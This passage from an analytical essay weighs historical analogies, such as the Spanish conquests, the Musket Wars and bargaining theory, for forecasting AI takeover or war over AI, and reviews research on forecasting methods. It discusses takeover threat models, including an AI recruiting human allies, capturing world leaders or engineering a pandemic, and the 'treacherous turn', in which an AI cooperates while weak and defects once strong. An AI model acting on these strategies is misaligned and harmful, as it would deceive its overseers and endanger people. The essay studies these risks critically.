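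Some historians see a much wider gap. One reader of the essay, which was published by the research group AI Impacts, quoted the military historian Bret Devereaux, who puts the armies of the Americas "thousands of years behind" those of Europe and Asia. He thinks a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. The historian Camilla Townsend also thinks technology explains the outcome, and according to Social Science Library she includes ships, books and navigation equipment. Matthew Restall, who wrote the well-known revisionist account *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), is more wary of this explanation. In a passage quoted by SuperSummary, he calls the belief that weapons explain everything a "modern manifestation of the old superiority myth". But according to ICT, he too counts Spanish steel among the causes, along with disease and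 local rivalries.

If Devereaux is right, Mexico and Peru are poor evidence that a slight advantage is enough. Albuquerque's campaigns are better evidence, since his enemies had gunpowder and sometimes more cannon than he did. But he captured ports rather than empires, and he could supply them by sea with ships that nobody in the region could match.

### Experience of earlier conquests

Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' other advantage was strategic and diplomatic skill, which they had gained from practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean. Pizarro consulted Cortés before he sailed, while the Incas had heard nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. Atahualpa let the Spaniards march past his forts and came to meet them with unarmed attendants.

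The story that the Aztecs mistook the Spaniards for gods is a legend. Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) traces it to a book published in 1552 by Cortés's former chaplain, who had never been to the Americas. Kokotajlo also rejects the story.

No AI will have practised taking over a world, so Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence could replace experience. The conquest is not evidence for this, because the Spanish were no more intelligent than the people they defeated. An AI might still have an advantage in knowledge, since a system trained on human writing would know far more about people than Cortés knew about Mexico, and people understand little of what goes on inside such systems. On the other hand, people have been writing about AI takeover for decades, while the Incas had no warning.

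### Local allies

By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up about 1% or less of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. Many of the other soldiers came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that had fought the Aztecs for decades, or from cities that resented paying them tribute. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, he therefore describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war among indigenous peoples. A less favorable review, Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), objected that earlier historians had already debunked many of his myths.

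In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were essential and describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. This makes it misleading to compare 500 men with an empire of millions, because the Spanish did not defeat the empire alone. Any explanation must also cover why the Spanish ended up in charge instead of the Tlaxcalans. One reason is that more Spaniards kept arriving, with a powerful kingdom behind them. Even so, they governed for years through local rulers and the existing tribute system.

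An AI in Cortés's position would need human groups that preferred dealing with it to dealing with their rivals. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay on LessWrong, adds that AI systems might compete with one another as the Spaniards did. Cortés attacked when he did partly to act before other Europeans could. An AI that feared being overtaken by another AI might likewise attack too early and rely on human helpers, and people could then defeat it.

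The essay says that the allies of the Spanish did well over the long run, whereas Kokotajlo says the Spanish broke their treaties. The history of Tlaxcala, one of those allies, partly supports both claims. Tlaxcala kept its own government and several privileges for centuries, but it was subject to the Spanish king, and epidemics killed most of its people.

### Capturing the ruler

Atahualpa's capture paralysed the Inca army, because his generals were afraid of getting him killed. Capturing Moctezuma was less effective. In May 1520, while Cortés was away, his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival. The city rose against the Spaniards even though they held the emperor, and it soon chose a new one. Kokotajlo believes that Cortés ruled Mexico through Moctezuma for several months before the uprising. Restall argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that Cortés largely invented this period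 of control to justify himself to his king.

The LessWrong essay includes a scenario in which an AI captures world leaders at a summit. Modern governments have deputies and rules of succession, so an AI would probably gain less from this than Pizarro gained from capturing Atahualpa. The conquistadors' earlier deception is a closer parallel. Both claimed to come in peace, and AI researchers fear a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough.

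### How much disease mattered

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who replied to AI Impacts, thought Kokotajlo had missed the main cause. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox and other diseases that killed huge numbers of people in the Americas. In most of Africa, where people had the same immunity, Europeans could not conquer much until the late nineteenth century.

Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, a force that seemed to have beaten an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. Barnett thought this arithmetic was wrong, because a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command and can hardly act together.

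The timing of the epidemics supports Barnett better in Peru than in Mexico. An epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two other sons then fought over the throne. In Mexico, as Kokotajlo points out, smallpox struck Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had entered the city, taken Moctezuma hostage and fled. It also killed many of Cortés's allies. The 90% figure covers repeated epidemics over about a century, and the first outbreak may have killed a third to a half of the population. The Black Death killed a similar share of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and small bands of outsiders did not take over kingdoms there, although any invaders would have been dying of it too.

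At first Kokotajlo conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew the concession after reading three history books. Before reading them, he had recorded his expectations in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, including that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. Afterwards he thought the chance was certainly above 10% and possibly above 50%.

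Writing predictions down in advance was good practice, but Kokotajlo scored them himself, using William Prescott's histories from the 1840s. Barnett notes that historians began to take disease seriously as the main cause of the conquest only in the 1960s, so Prescott is a poor source for settling this question. The title of a recent review of scholarship, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, suggests that specialists now want to free the field from his influence.

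Barnett draws the lesson that researchers should study whether AI could create pandemics. A disease that killed people and left computers unharmed would resemble smallpox in Mexico more closely than any new weapon would. But an AI would need someone to keep the power stations running, at least at first.

### Expeditions that failed

Asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that perhaps a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. Others were defeated outright. In 1517 the Maya killed about half of a Spanish expedition to Yucatan. Of the roughly 300 men who marched into Florida in 1528, four reached Mexico. Spanish Jesuits sailed to Virginia in 1570 to found a mission, and the next year their interpreter, Paquiquineo, led a revolt that killed all but one of the Europeans there. The New York Review of Books reports that King Philip II then cancelled further exploration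 of that coast. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed a Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for three more centuries. Outside the Americas, Chinese fleets beat the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522.

These failures are compatible with Kokotajlo's claim that such conquests are occasionally possible, but they show that we cannot estimate how likely one is from three successes. They also suggest that centralised states were easier to take over. The Maya had no single emperor to capture, and their last independent kingdom fell only in 1697. The modern world has nearly two hundred governments, which should make it harder to take over by capturing a single leader, though a few companies run much of its computing.

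### The Musket Wars

In New Zealand the new weapons arrived without an invading army. Māori began buying muskets from European traders in the early nineteenth century, and between 1807 and 1837 they fought as many as 3,000 battles and raids among themselves. Muskets did not guarantee victory. In about 1807 the Ngāpuhi people carried a few muskets into battle and lost, because their enemies ambushed them and attacked while they were reloading.

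By 1818 the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika had enough muskets to raid the Bay of Plenty, where people still fought with wooden and stone weapons. He put his captives to work preparing flax, which he traded for more muskets. Other tribes then had to arm themselves to survive. The fighting peaked in 1832 and 1833 and declined once most tribes had muskets and none could expect an easy victory. In 1835 two Māori groups invaded the Chatham Islands and killed or enslaved the Moriori, whose law forbade killing.

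The Musket Wars are a better precedent for people fighting each other with AI than for AI systems fighting people, since muskets have no goals. Hongi Hika used his early lead in muskets to build a bigger one, as a leading AI developer might by reinvesting its profits. His lead faded because traders would sell muskets to anyone with flax. A company or government with a powerful AI could refuse to share it, so its lead might last much longer.

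### Goldstein's argument from the theory of war

Goldstein also fears a war between humans and AI systems, but he argues from the bargaining theory of war and uses history only for illustration. He thinks two obstacles to peace that the theory identifies, disagreement about who would win and promises that nobody can enforce, would be unusually serious between humans and AI systems.

Humans and AI systems might fight over data and networks instead of land, and at speeds humans can't follow. Biological weapons would not harm software. Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone does not cause war, because both sides might be uncertain in the same way, but he expects people to be overconfident. Someone who thinks of AI systems as obedient tools may see no reason to bargain with them. Bluffing would also be easier when nobody can measure an AI's strength.

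Promises would be unreliable because AI systems would keep getting stronger. Developers can make them more capable by using more data and computing power, and AI systems may increasingly improve one another. Goldstein also cites research in which larger models suddenly acquired abilities that smaller ones lacked. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) disputed this evidence, arguing that many of these jumps appear only because the tests give no credit for partly correct answers. If progress is smoother than Goldstein thinks, the two sides could more easily adjust their bargain as power shifts.

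Goldstein then asks what would keep such a war limited once it had started. He gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. If a side thinks its opponent will show restraint with probability q, restraint is worth 0.4q to it and unlimited war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). Restraint is better only if q is above one half.

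Human enemies can reach that level of confidence by relying on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These limits work best when each side can answer a violation in kind. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that people could offer to spare in return for the safety of their own. Some data centres are inside human cities, so attacking them would also kill people.

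### Possible settlements

Goldstein considers several ways to make peace more likely. Limiting how fast AI improves, and stopping AI systems from improving each other, would slow the shift in power. Better tests and wargames might help the two sides agree about who would win a war. People could also give AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war might stay within its borders, but this would give AI systems a secure base and strengthen them in the next dispute. He borrows another idea from Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that the nuclear powers publish price lists for destroyed cities. In the AI version, each human city would be matched with a computing cluster.

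Property and contract rights would let AI systems trade with people and give them more to lose from war. This could make war less likely, though Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. Goldstein also suggests making AI systems citizens of democracies, or founding a democratic AI state, because democracies rarely fight each other. But an AI that could copy itself could gain extra votes by doing so.

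Some of his proposals conflict. He suggests building AI systems with very different designs so that they find it hard to act together against humanity, but systems that can't act together also can't make a treaty together.

### Objections to Goldstein

One reader of Goldstein's forum post doubted that a conflict would have one human side and one AI side. Goldstein replied that an AI, or a group of them, needs only enough power to compete with human states. That much power is enough for a war, but a peace deal with one group would not bind the others. Another reader rejected Goldstein's assumption that human-level AI covers a wide range of abilities. If AI systems pass through that range quickly, the two sides would have little time to bargain. A third reader compared dangerous AI to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein's analysis covers only AI that reasons strategically,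 so it does not apply to such a system.

A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* makes the opposite complaint about such forecasts, that models of war rarely predict war as the normal outcome, even between parties with unequal power and conflicting goals. Goldstein starts from the same observation but disagrees about how serious the obstacles to a settlement would be. He gives no checkable probability of war.

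### What the conquest adds to the theory

Kokotajlo and Goldstein agree that AI systems could be dangerous without being overwhelmingly stronger than humanity. They also think people may misjudge what AI systems can do, and they give reasons to distrust the promises of a party that is gaining power. The conquest vividly illustrates misjudgement and broken promises but adds nothing to the theory, which already explains when each leads to war. The conquest also offers little evidence about which settlements might last, because the conquistadors wanted to rule and had no need to share power once they could.

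The conquest of Mexico shows how a newcomer can gain power by joining one local enemy against another, as the Spanish did when they allied with the Tlaxcalans against the Aztecs. Goldstein's model cannot show this because it has only two sides. An AI might gain power the same way by helping one country or company against its rivals, and each one it offered to help might have good reasons to accept.

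Moctezuma could probably have destroyed Cortés's 500 men in 1519, but he let them into his capital because he did not know how much stronger they would become. This was also the opposite of what Goldstein fears, which is that a side losing ground will attack while it still can.

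## How well historical analogies have predicted conflict

A forecaster can find precedents both for waiting too long to fight, as Moctezuma did, and for the opposite mistake of fighting out of fear of waiting, as Germany may have done in 1914. Researchers have measured how often forecasts based on precedents are right, but mainly for disputes much smaller than a war.

### Eight real disputes

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts to predict the outcomes of eight real conflicts. In one conflict, two neighbouring countries had moved troops to their border and one was threatening to bomb the other's new dam. The rest were civilian disputes, such as a nurses' pay claim, a hostile takeover bid and artists occupying a gallery. The experts read a description of at most two pages, often with the names disguised, and chose one of three to six possible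 outcomes. The researchers discarded answers from anyone who recognised the case.

Some experts simply made a prediction. Others used a procedure called structured analogies, which has five steps:

1. An organiser writes a short, neutral description of the conflict, with a list of possible outcomes if there is one.
2. The organiser recruits experts who probably know of similar situations, ideally at least five of them.
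3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, without yet asking how similar they are.
4. The expert lists what each case has in common with the conflict and how it differs, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and notes which possible outcome the case matches.
5. The organiser applies a fixed rule to turn these answers into a forecast. In the experiment, the forecast was the outcome of whichever case the expert had rated most similar.

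| Basis of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Picking an outcome at random | 28% |
| Experts without the procedure | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts who gave one analogy | 38% |
| Experts who gave two or more | 56% |
| Experts who gave two or more and knew the closest at first hand | 60% |

Experts who did not use structured analogies barely beat chance. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, their high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time, compared with 41% for their low-confidence ones. Among experts who did use structured analogies, those with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than the others, and discussing the problem with colleagues made no real difference.

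Direct knowledge of the precedent helped more. Forecasts based on something the expert or someone close to them had lived through were right 49% of the time, against 37% for those based on other people's accounts. Thinking of several cases may help because an expert who stops at the first may have picked it to support a conclusion they had already reached. Green and Armstrong cite American officials who approved an oil refinery in Maine after looking at a single precedent, Milford Haven in Wales. That port had not been open long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a tanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

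The fixed rule also did better than the experts' own judgement. After listing their analogies, the experts made their own predictions, which were right 42% of the time. In 22 cases their predictions contradicted their own analogies. Only 25% of those predictions were correct, whereas the rule would have got 45% right from the same analogies. Pooling every analogy and choosing the most common outcome was right only 40% of the time, so relying on one close match worked better than counting looser ones.

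The experiment was small. The 60% figure comes from 23 forecasts, and the researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random, so those who thought of several analogies may simply have known more. The border dispute, the only one of the eight cases that involved armies, also had a large effect on the average. Structured analogies were right in 92% of forecasts about it, against 50% for experts without the procedure. Without that case, the two averages would be 39% and 29%. In the takeover bid, structured analogies were right only 8% of the time, well below chance, because most of the precedents the experts thought of suggested the wrong outcome.

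The procedure would be hard to use for a war over superintelligence. Experts on strikes and takeovers have seen many of them, often in person, and can list how they usually end. Nobody has lived through a dispute over superintelligence, and those who forecast one know their precedents from books. In the experiment, forecasts based on that kind of knowledge were accurate 37% of the time.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

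In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to send large forces to keep communists from taking over South Vietnam. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) studied how precedents influenced Johnson and his advisers. He argues that they used history to work out what was happening and what to do, not only to justify what they had already decided, as politicians often do. Johnson's private notes support this, since he had nobody to persuade in them. In one note, quoted in *Beware of Munich* (Khong 2021), he wrote: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand."

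Johnson took the Munich agreement of 1938 to mean that giving way in Vietnam would lead to a bigger war. The analogy helped him judge what was at stake but was little help in deciding how to fight. In Khong's account, the Korean War was the guide for that decision. American troops had saved South Korea from a communist invasion in 1950, but China entered the war when those troops advanced towards its border. Johnson's advisers concluded that intervention could succeed if it did not provoke China. Khong thinks this explains why Johnson rejected both withdrawal and an all-out attack on North Vietnam, and chose gradual bombing and a steady build-up of troops.

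George Ball, a senior State Department official, looked instead to France, which had given up its war in Vietnam after Vietnamese communists besieged and captured a French army at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Ball expected the United States to fail too. His colleagues replied that France had been fighting for a colony, with a divided public at home. Ball also pointed out that South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had a weak government and faced mostly guerrillas. His forecast proved much better than his colleagues'. The communists won in 1975, after a war that killed more than 50,000 American soldiers and, by Khong's count, millions of Vietnamese.

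Khong found that leaders tend to choose precedents for their surface resemblance to the present, often from events they remember, and then keep them by explaining away evidence that doesn't fit. Ball's list of differences did not change his colleagues' minds, nor did repeated warnings from Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, that Vietnam was not another Munich.

Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had handled East Asian affairs during the Korean War, and Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government while it was fighting in Vietnam. Each knew his own precedent well, but they reached opposite conclusions in 1965. In the experiment with eight disputes, experts with direct experience did best when they could also think of other cases.

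According to Khong, specialists have found that analogies generally mislead policymakers. But those specialists mostly study famous decisions, which often become famous because they went badly. President Kennedy's use of 1914 during the Cuban missile crisis is a counterexample. Khong's objection to the Munich analogy is harder to answer. The analogy assumes that Britain could have stopped Hitler by standing firm in 1938, which nobody can check, so people who cite it are assuming that a forceful response would work.

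### Cues that should not matter

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich (1981) showed in an experiment that small cues can call up a historical precedent. Students taking a course on international conflict read about an imaginary crisis in which a dictatorship threatened a small democracy, and recommended what the United States should do. In one version, refugees fled in railway boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall. Students who read the first version, which evoked the Second World War, favoured stronger intervention than those who read the second, which evoked Vietnam. Yet the two groups did not differ in how similar they thought the crisis was to either war, so the students were apparently unaware of the influence. Terms such as "arms race" and "Manhattan Project" could affect readers of AI forecasts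 in the same way, although a classroom exercise can't show how strongly such cues would affect an expert with months to think.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials how to use history, recommended first separating what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what is presumed, then listing the similarities and differences between the precedent and the present. One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976, when American officials feared a repeat of the deadly 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no pandemic came. A list of differences would have included the new virus's failure to spread beyond one army base.

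The structured analogies method includes a similar step, so the experiment offers some support for Neustadt and May's advice. But the experiment tested the whole procedure at once, so the improvement may have come instead from searching for several cases or from the fixed rule. Ball's experience suggests that listing differences does little good when leaders have already chosen their precedent.

### One big idea or many

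Philip Tetlock spent two decades scoring political predictions. In an early study, which Green and Armstrong cite, 20 experts did no better than chance at forecasting the outcomes of foreign-policy conflicts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. On average, the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a recent trend would continue.

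Tetlock found that how experts reasoned mattered more to their accuracy than their politics or qualifications. "Hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big idea, were less accurate than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range predictions in their own field, perhaps because their knowledge helped them find reasons why their big idea still held. Someone who sees the rivalry over AI as 1914 again, and fits each new event into that story, is reasoning like a hedgehog. Even the foxes, however, were less accurate than formal statistical models.

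Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament that American intelligence funded from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as border clashes and elections, usually less than a year away. The best, whom the project called superforecasters, stayed well ahead of the others year after year. They typically started with a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event had happened, and then adjusted for what was unusual about the present case. Less than an hour of training that included this technique improved accuracy by roughly 6 to 11%.

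Green and Armstrong retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows why a base rate helps. Kahneman was on a team designing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to have a proposal ready in 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. Kahneman had asked an experienced colleague how similar teams had fared, and the colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years.

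The base rate of war depends on which past cases count as similar to the competition over AI. Most of the rivalries in Allison's dataset ended in war, but most of the great-power disputes in Wallace's dataset did not, so a forecaster would first have to decide whether the competition is more like a long rivalry or a single dispute. A superforecaster would probably consult both datasets without relying heavily on either.

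### Statistical models

Statistical models look for patterns across many cases. Jack Goldstone and colleagues (2010) built one from data on political instability around the world since 1955. It used a handful of facts about each country, such as its type of government, its infant mortality and whether its neighbours were at war. Two years in advance, the model correctly distinguished countries that would face civil war or a collapse of government from stable ones more than 80% of the time.

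Even that much accuracy produces many false alarms, because these crises are rare. Suppose that 3 of 160 countries will have a crisis, and that a model correctly classifies 80% of the countries that will have one and 80% of those that won't. It will probably identify two or three of the crises, but it will also flag about 31 countries that stay calm, so fewer than one warning in ten will be correct.

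Explaining past wars is also easier than predicting new ones. In 2010 Michael Ward and colleagues tested a well-known statistical model of civil war that James Fearon helped build. The model never assigned a probability above one half to a civil war that was about to start. Newer systems do better, including ViEWS, which researchers in Sweden and Norway use to forecast deaths from armed conflict up to three years ahead. But the strongest predictor of violence is recent violence. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh found that outbreaks are much harder to predict in countries with no recent conflict, and a war between the United States and China over AI would be that kind of outbreak.

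Wars between states are even rarer, and none on Clauset's list were fought between states with AI systems that could replace their scientists or soldiers. A model can estimate how often large wars have occurred, but there are no data on how advanced AI would change that rate.

### War games

In a war game, people play governments and react to one another, so the game can explore a conflict with no precedent. The technique has had some success with ordinary disputes. In simulated interaction, people play the parties to a conflict, and the outcome they reach becomes the forecast. INFORMS reports that this cut error by 47% in Green's tests. Measured against chance, that means about 62% of the forecasts were right, more than with structured analogies overall.

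Some war games have also produced good warnings. In September 1964 American officials played a game called Sigma II-64, in which bombing failed to make North Vietnam give up and drew the United States further into the war. President Johnson began bombing the next year. His government would have had a better forecast if it had trusted the game more and the Korean precedent less. But people remember the games that came true, and nobody has a complete record of the others.

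RAND has run several games about AGI. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, in which players explore when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's progress. The game is also meant to show how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks players take, and what makes the competition more stable. RAND presents its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game that covers relations between states more broadly, including the economic and cultural effects of AGI.

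*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an earlier exercise in which players who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive American response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's argument that expectations about AGI drive the temptation to attack. The confirmation is weak, though, because players who say they would take a risk in an exercise might be more cautious if real cities were in danger.

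War games can't show how likely a conflict is when their designers have written it into the scenario. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven two-hour games about unrest inside the United States. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes the scenario, in which China exploits American anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then attacks AI infrastructure. The players had trouble telling protest from foreign sabotage quickly enough to respond. This finding is useful for planning a response, but the players did not decide whether China would attack.

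AI models can now play such games, which makes it easy to repeat them hundreds of times. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. How far the players escalated depended on the objectives they were given, so a designer could change the forecast by rewording the instructions. League and Dawson also warn that such experiments often have few runs and leave important variables uncontrolled. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that governments should not base plans or policy on games run with language models unless someone has made an auditable case that this is safe. One of his concerns is that a model acting as referee can itself cause escalation, because the players treat its description of events as fact.

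### Forecasting platforms and panels

Forecasting websites and panels combine the judgements of many people and score them afterwards. For rare events, the scores are a poor guide to who is right. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose a platform asks about 100 possible wars and two of them break out. Someone who gave every war a 0% chance would score 0.0200. Someone who gave each war a 2% chance, which matches the actual rate, would score 0.0196. The two scores are almost the same, even though the first forecaster ruled out two wars that happened.

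The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran a large tournament on long-term risks in 2022. The median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. In a 2024 study by the institute, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median nuclear expert gave 5%.

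Neither question measures the probability of a war over AI. The first includes disasters without war, and the second includes nuclear wars that have nothing to do with AI. Delaney's estimates of how China would respond to an American lead are more relevant, but they concern sabotage, which is not necessarily war. Even a question specifically about war over AI would be hard to score. If China invaded Taiwan, with its chip factories, people could disagree for years about whether AI was the cause.

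The institute has since checked some of the tournament's short-term questions. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is one reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of the danger from AI, but not a strong one, because forecasters who did better on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long-term risks than the rest.

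### Forecasts decades ahead

Most of the forecasts that researchers have scored covered less than five years. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined longer-range forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Some long-range forecasting therefore seems possible, at least for a slow process that experts already understand, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, which governments had been building for more than forty years by 1988.

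There is much less evidence about technologies that do not exist yet. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of the foundation Open Philanthropy looked for old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. He concluded that little could be learned from them, mainly because most were too vague to score or gave no probabilities. One of the few remarkable forecasts is in H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which described aircraft dropping atomic bombs in a world war in the 1950s. Wells was right about the weapon and nearly right about its date, but the war he imagined between nuclear powers has not happened. De Garis expects his war late this century, so nobody can score his forecast for decades.

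## Arguments for and against reasoning from past wars

Nobody can yet score a forecast of war over AI, so people can judge such forecasts only by the reasoning behind them. Much of the argument is about which past cases a forecaster should count.

### Choosing the reference class

The United States and China belong to several reference classes. They are a ruling and a rising power, great-power rivals, and nuclear-armed states.

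Allison's cases give the highest rate of war, 12 of 16. A forecaster could instead look only at great powers since 1945. The United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China form three pairs of rivals, if Britain and France count as part of the American side. Only the United States and China fought a war, in Korea. The Soviet-Chinese border clashes of 1969 killed too few people to meet the usual threshold for a war.

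One could also count hostile pairs in which both sides have nuclear weapons. This adds India and Pakistan, India and China, and the United States and North Korea, for a total of six pairs. It excludes the Korean War because China had no nuclear weapons at the time. The only war left is the one India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999.

The shares are hard to compare because some rivalries lasted much longer than others, so the table also gives the chance of war per decade. For Allison's rivalries, this figure is based on an assumed average length of 50 years. The great-power pairs were rivals for roughly 125 years in total, counting each pair separately, and the nuclear-armed pairs for roughly 180.

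| Reference class | Ended in war | Share | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising and ruling powers | 12 of 16 | 75% | 24% |
| Great-power rivals since 1945 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 8% |
| Hostile nuclear-armed pairs | 1 of 6 | 17% | 6% |

The choice of reference class therefore changes the ten-year forecast by a factor of four. These figures cover war for any reason. If AI were the main cause of a quarter of such wars, the chance of a war over AI would be about 6%, 2% or 1.4%.

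The two lower figures are fragile because each depends on a single war. Both would have doubled if the clashes of 1969 had killed a few hundred more soldiers. If the fighting at Kargil had killed somewhat fewer, the nuclear-armed pairs would have had no wars at all, but that would not mean the risk is zero.

Someone who favours base rates can answer that the choice of reference class is not arbitrary. Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive, which is a good reason to prefer cases that involve them over the wars of the Habsburgs. But that answer depends on a theory of why wars happen, so base rates cannot replace such a theory. Even rough base rates are still useful for catching extreme forecasts. Someone who thinks a war between the United States and China is 90% likely within ten years needs strong evidence that this rivalry is unlike all the earlier ones.

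### The quarrel over the "outside view"

AI forecasters have argued about base rates using the term "outside view". The term originally meant ignoring the details of a case and looking at how similar cases turned out. Taking the "inside view" means reasoning from those details.

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues for forecasting from historical rates instead of stories, which are good for explaining a risk but mostly too specific to be probable. For example, if a story about war over AI needs five steps, and each is 70% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 17% chance of happening. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes for disasters caused by superhuman AI. He thought nobody had tried this before, largely because such AI is unprecedented.

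Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on the conquistadors, argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (first posted in 2021) that the outside view would work much better if there had been many AGI takeoffs to learn from. He has heard people argue that forecasters must use the outside view because nobody has ever seen AGI take off, and he calls this backwards.

Kokotajlo mainly objects that the term "outside view" has come to cover too much. People use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, or feeling that a prediction is too weird to be true. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. Research supports using reference classes in some settings, and he thinks people wrongly credit the other methods with that support. Someone who says that war over AI is unlikely "on the outside view" may have counted past cases or may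 only have a hunch. Kokotajlo therefore wants people to drop the term and name the method they used.

He says analogy is like a reference class "but with lower standards", because the sample can be small and the similarity weak. His own comparison with three conquistadors is an analogy by that definition, as are most comparisons with 1914 or the early nuclear age, which usually rest on one case.

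Some forecasters reply that even a poor reference class is more reliable than a detailed model, because people are so bad at building them. The experiment with eight real disputes lends this some support, since experts without a structured procedure barely beat chance. But a poor reference class can also mislead, as the precedents for the takeover bid did in the same experiment. Kokotajlo's advice makes it easier to see when a forecaster has no data, but it does not settle which method is best.

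### Wars that did not happen

Writers who start from a war and look back for its causes can make almost any common condition seem dangerous. Suppose 20 of 100 serious disputes ended in war, and an arms race preceded 15 of those wars. Someone who studied only the wars would find an arms race before 75% of them and might conclude that arms races cause war. The table adds the 80 disputes that ended peacefully.

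| | War | No war | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 15 | 60 | 20% |
| No arms race | 5 | 20 | 20% |

In this example, arms races made no difference to the risk of war, because they were as common before peaceful outcomes as before wars. If only 20 of the 80 peaceful disputes had involved an arms race, the risk of war would have been 43% with an arms race and 8% without one. If 76 had, the risk would have been 16% with an arms race and 56% without one, and arms races would have seemed to prevent war. The 20 wars are the same in all three versions, so nobody could tell the versions apart by studying wars alone. The dataset on fanaticism and Goldstein's list of power shifts both lack the second column.

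A researcher needs a rule for choosing cases that does not depend on how they ended. Nine countries have built nuclear weapons since the United States did, and no rival clearly went to war to stop any of them. This is not strong evidence that preventive war is rare, because the list includes only countries that succeeded. It omits Iraq and Syria, whose reactors Israel bombed. A better list would include every serious weapons programme, whether or not it produced a bomb.

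The list should also leave out pairs of countries that had no real chance of fighting. The political scientists James Mahoney and Gary Goertz (2004) call this the possibility principle. Including Bolivia and Mongolia, for example, which have never fought each other, would make war look rarer than it is among rivals. The line is hard to draw because war can look impossible where deterrence works very well. Peaceful cases also leave fewer records. Wars produce inquiries, memoirs and captured archives, whereas a leader who considers an attack and decides against it may never write it down.

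Studying only wars is sometimes reasonable. If someone claims that great powers fight only when one of them fears decline, a single war without that fear refutes the claim. A historian can also work out how one war began by reading the documents. But forecasters usually want to know how much a condition raises the risk of war, which requires studying cases that stayed peaceful too.

### Tooze's objection

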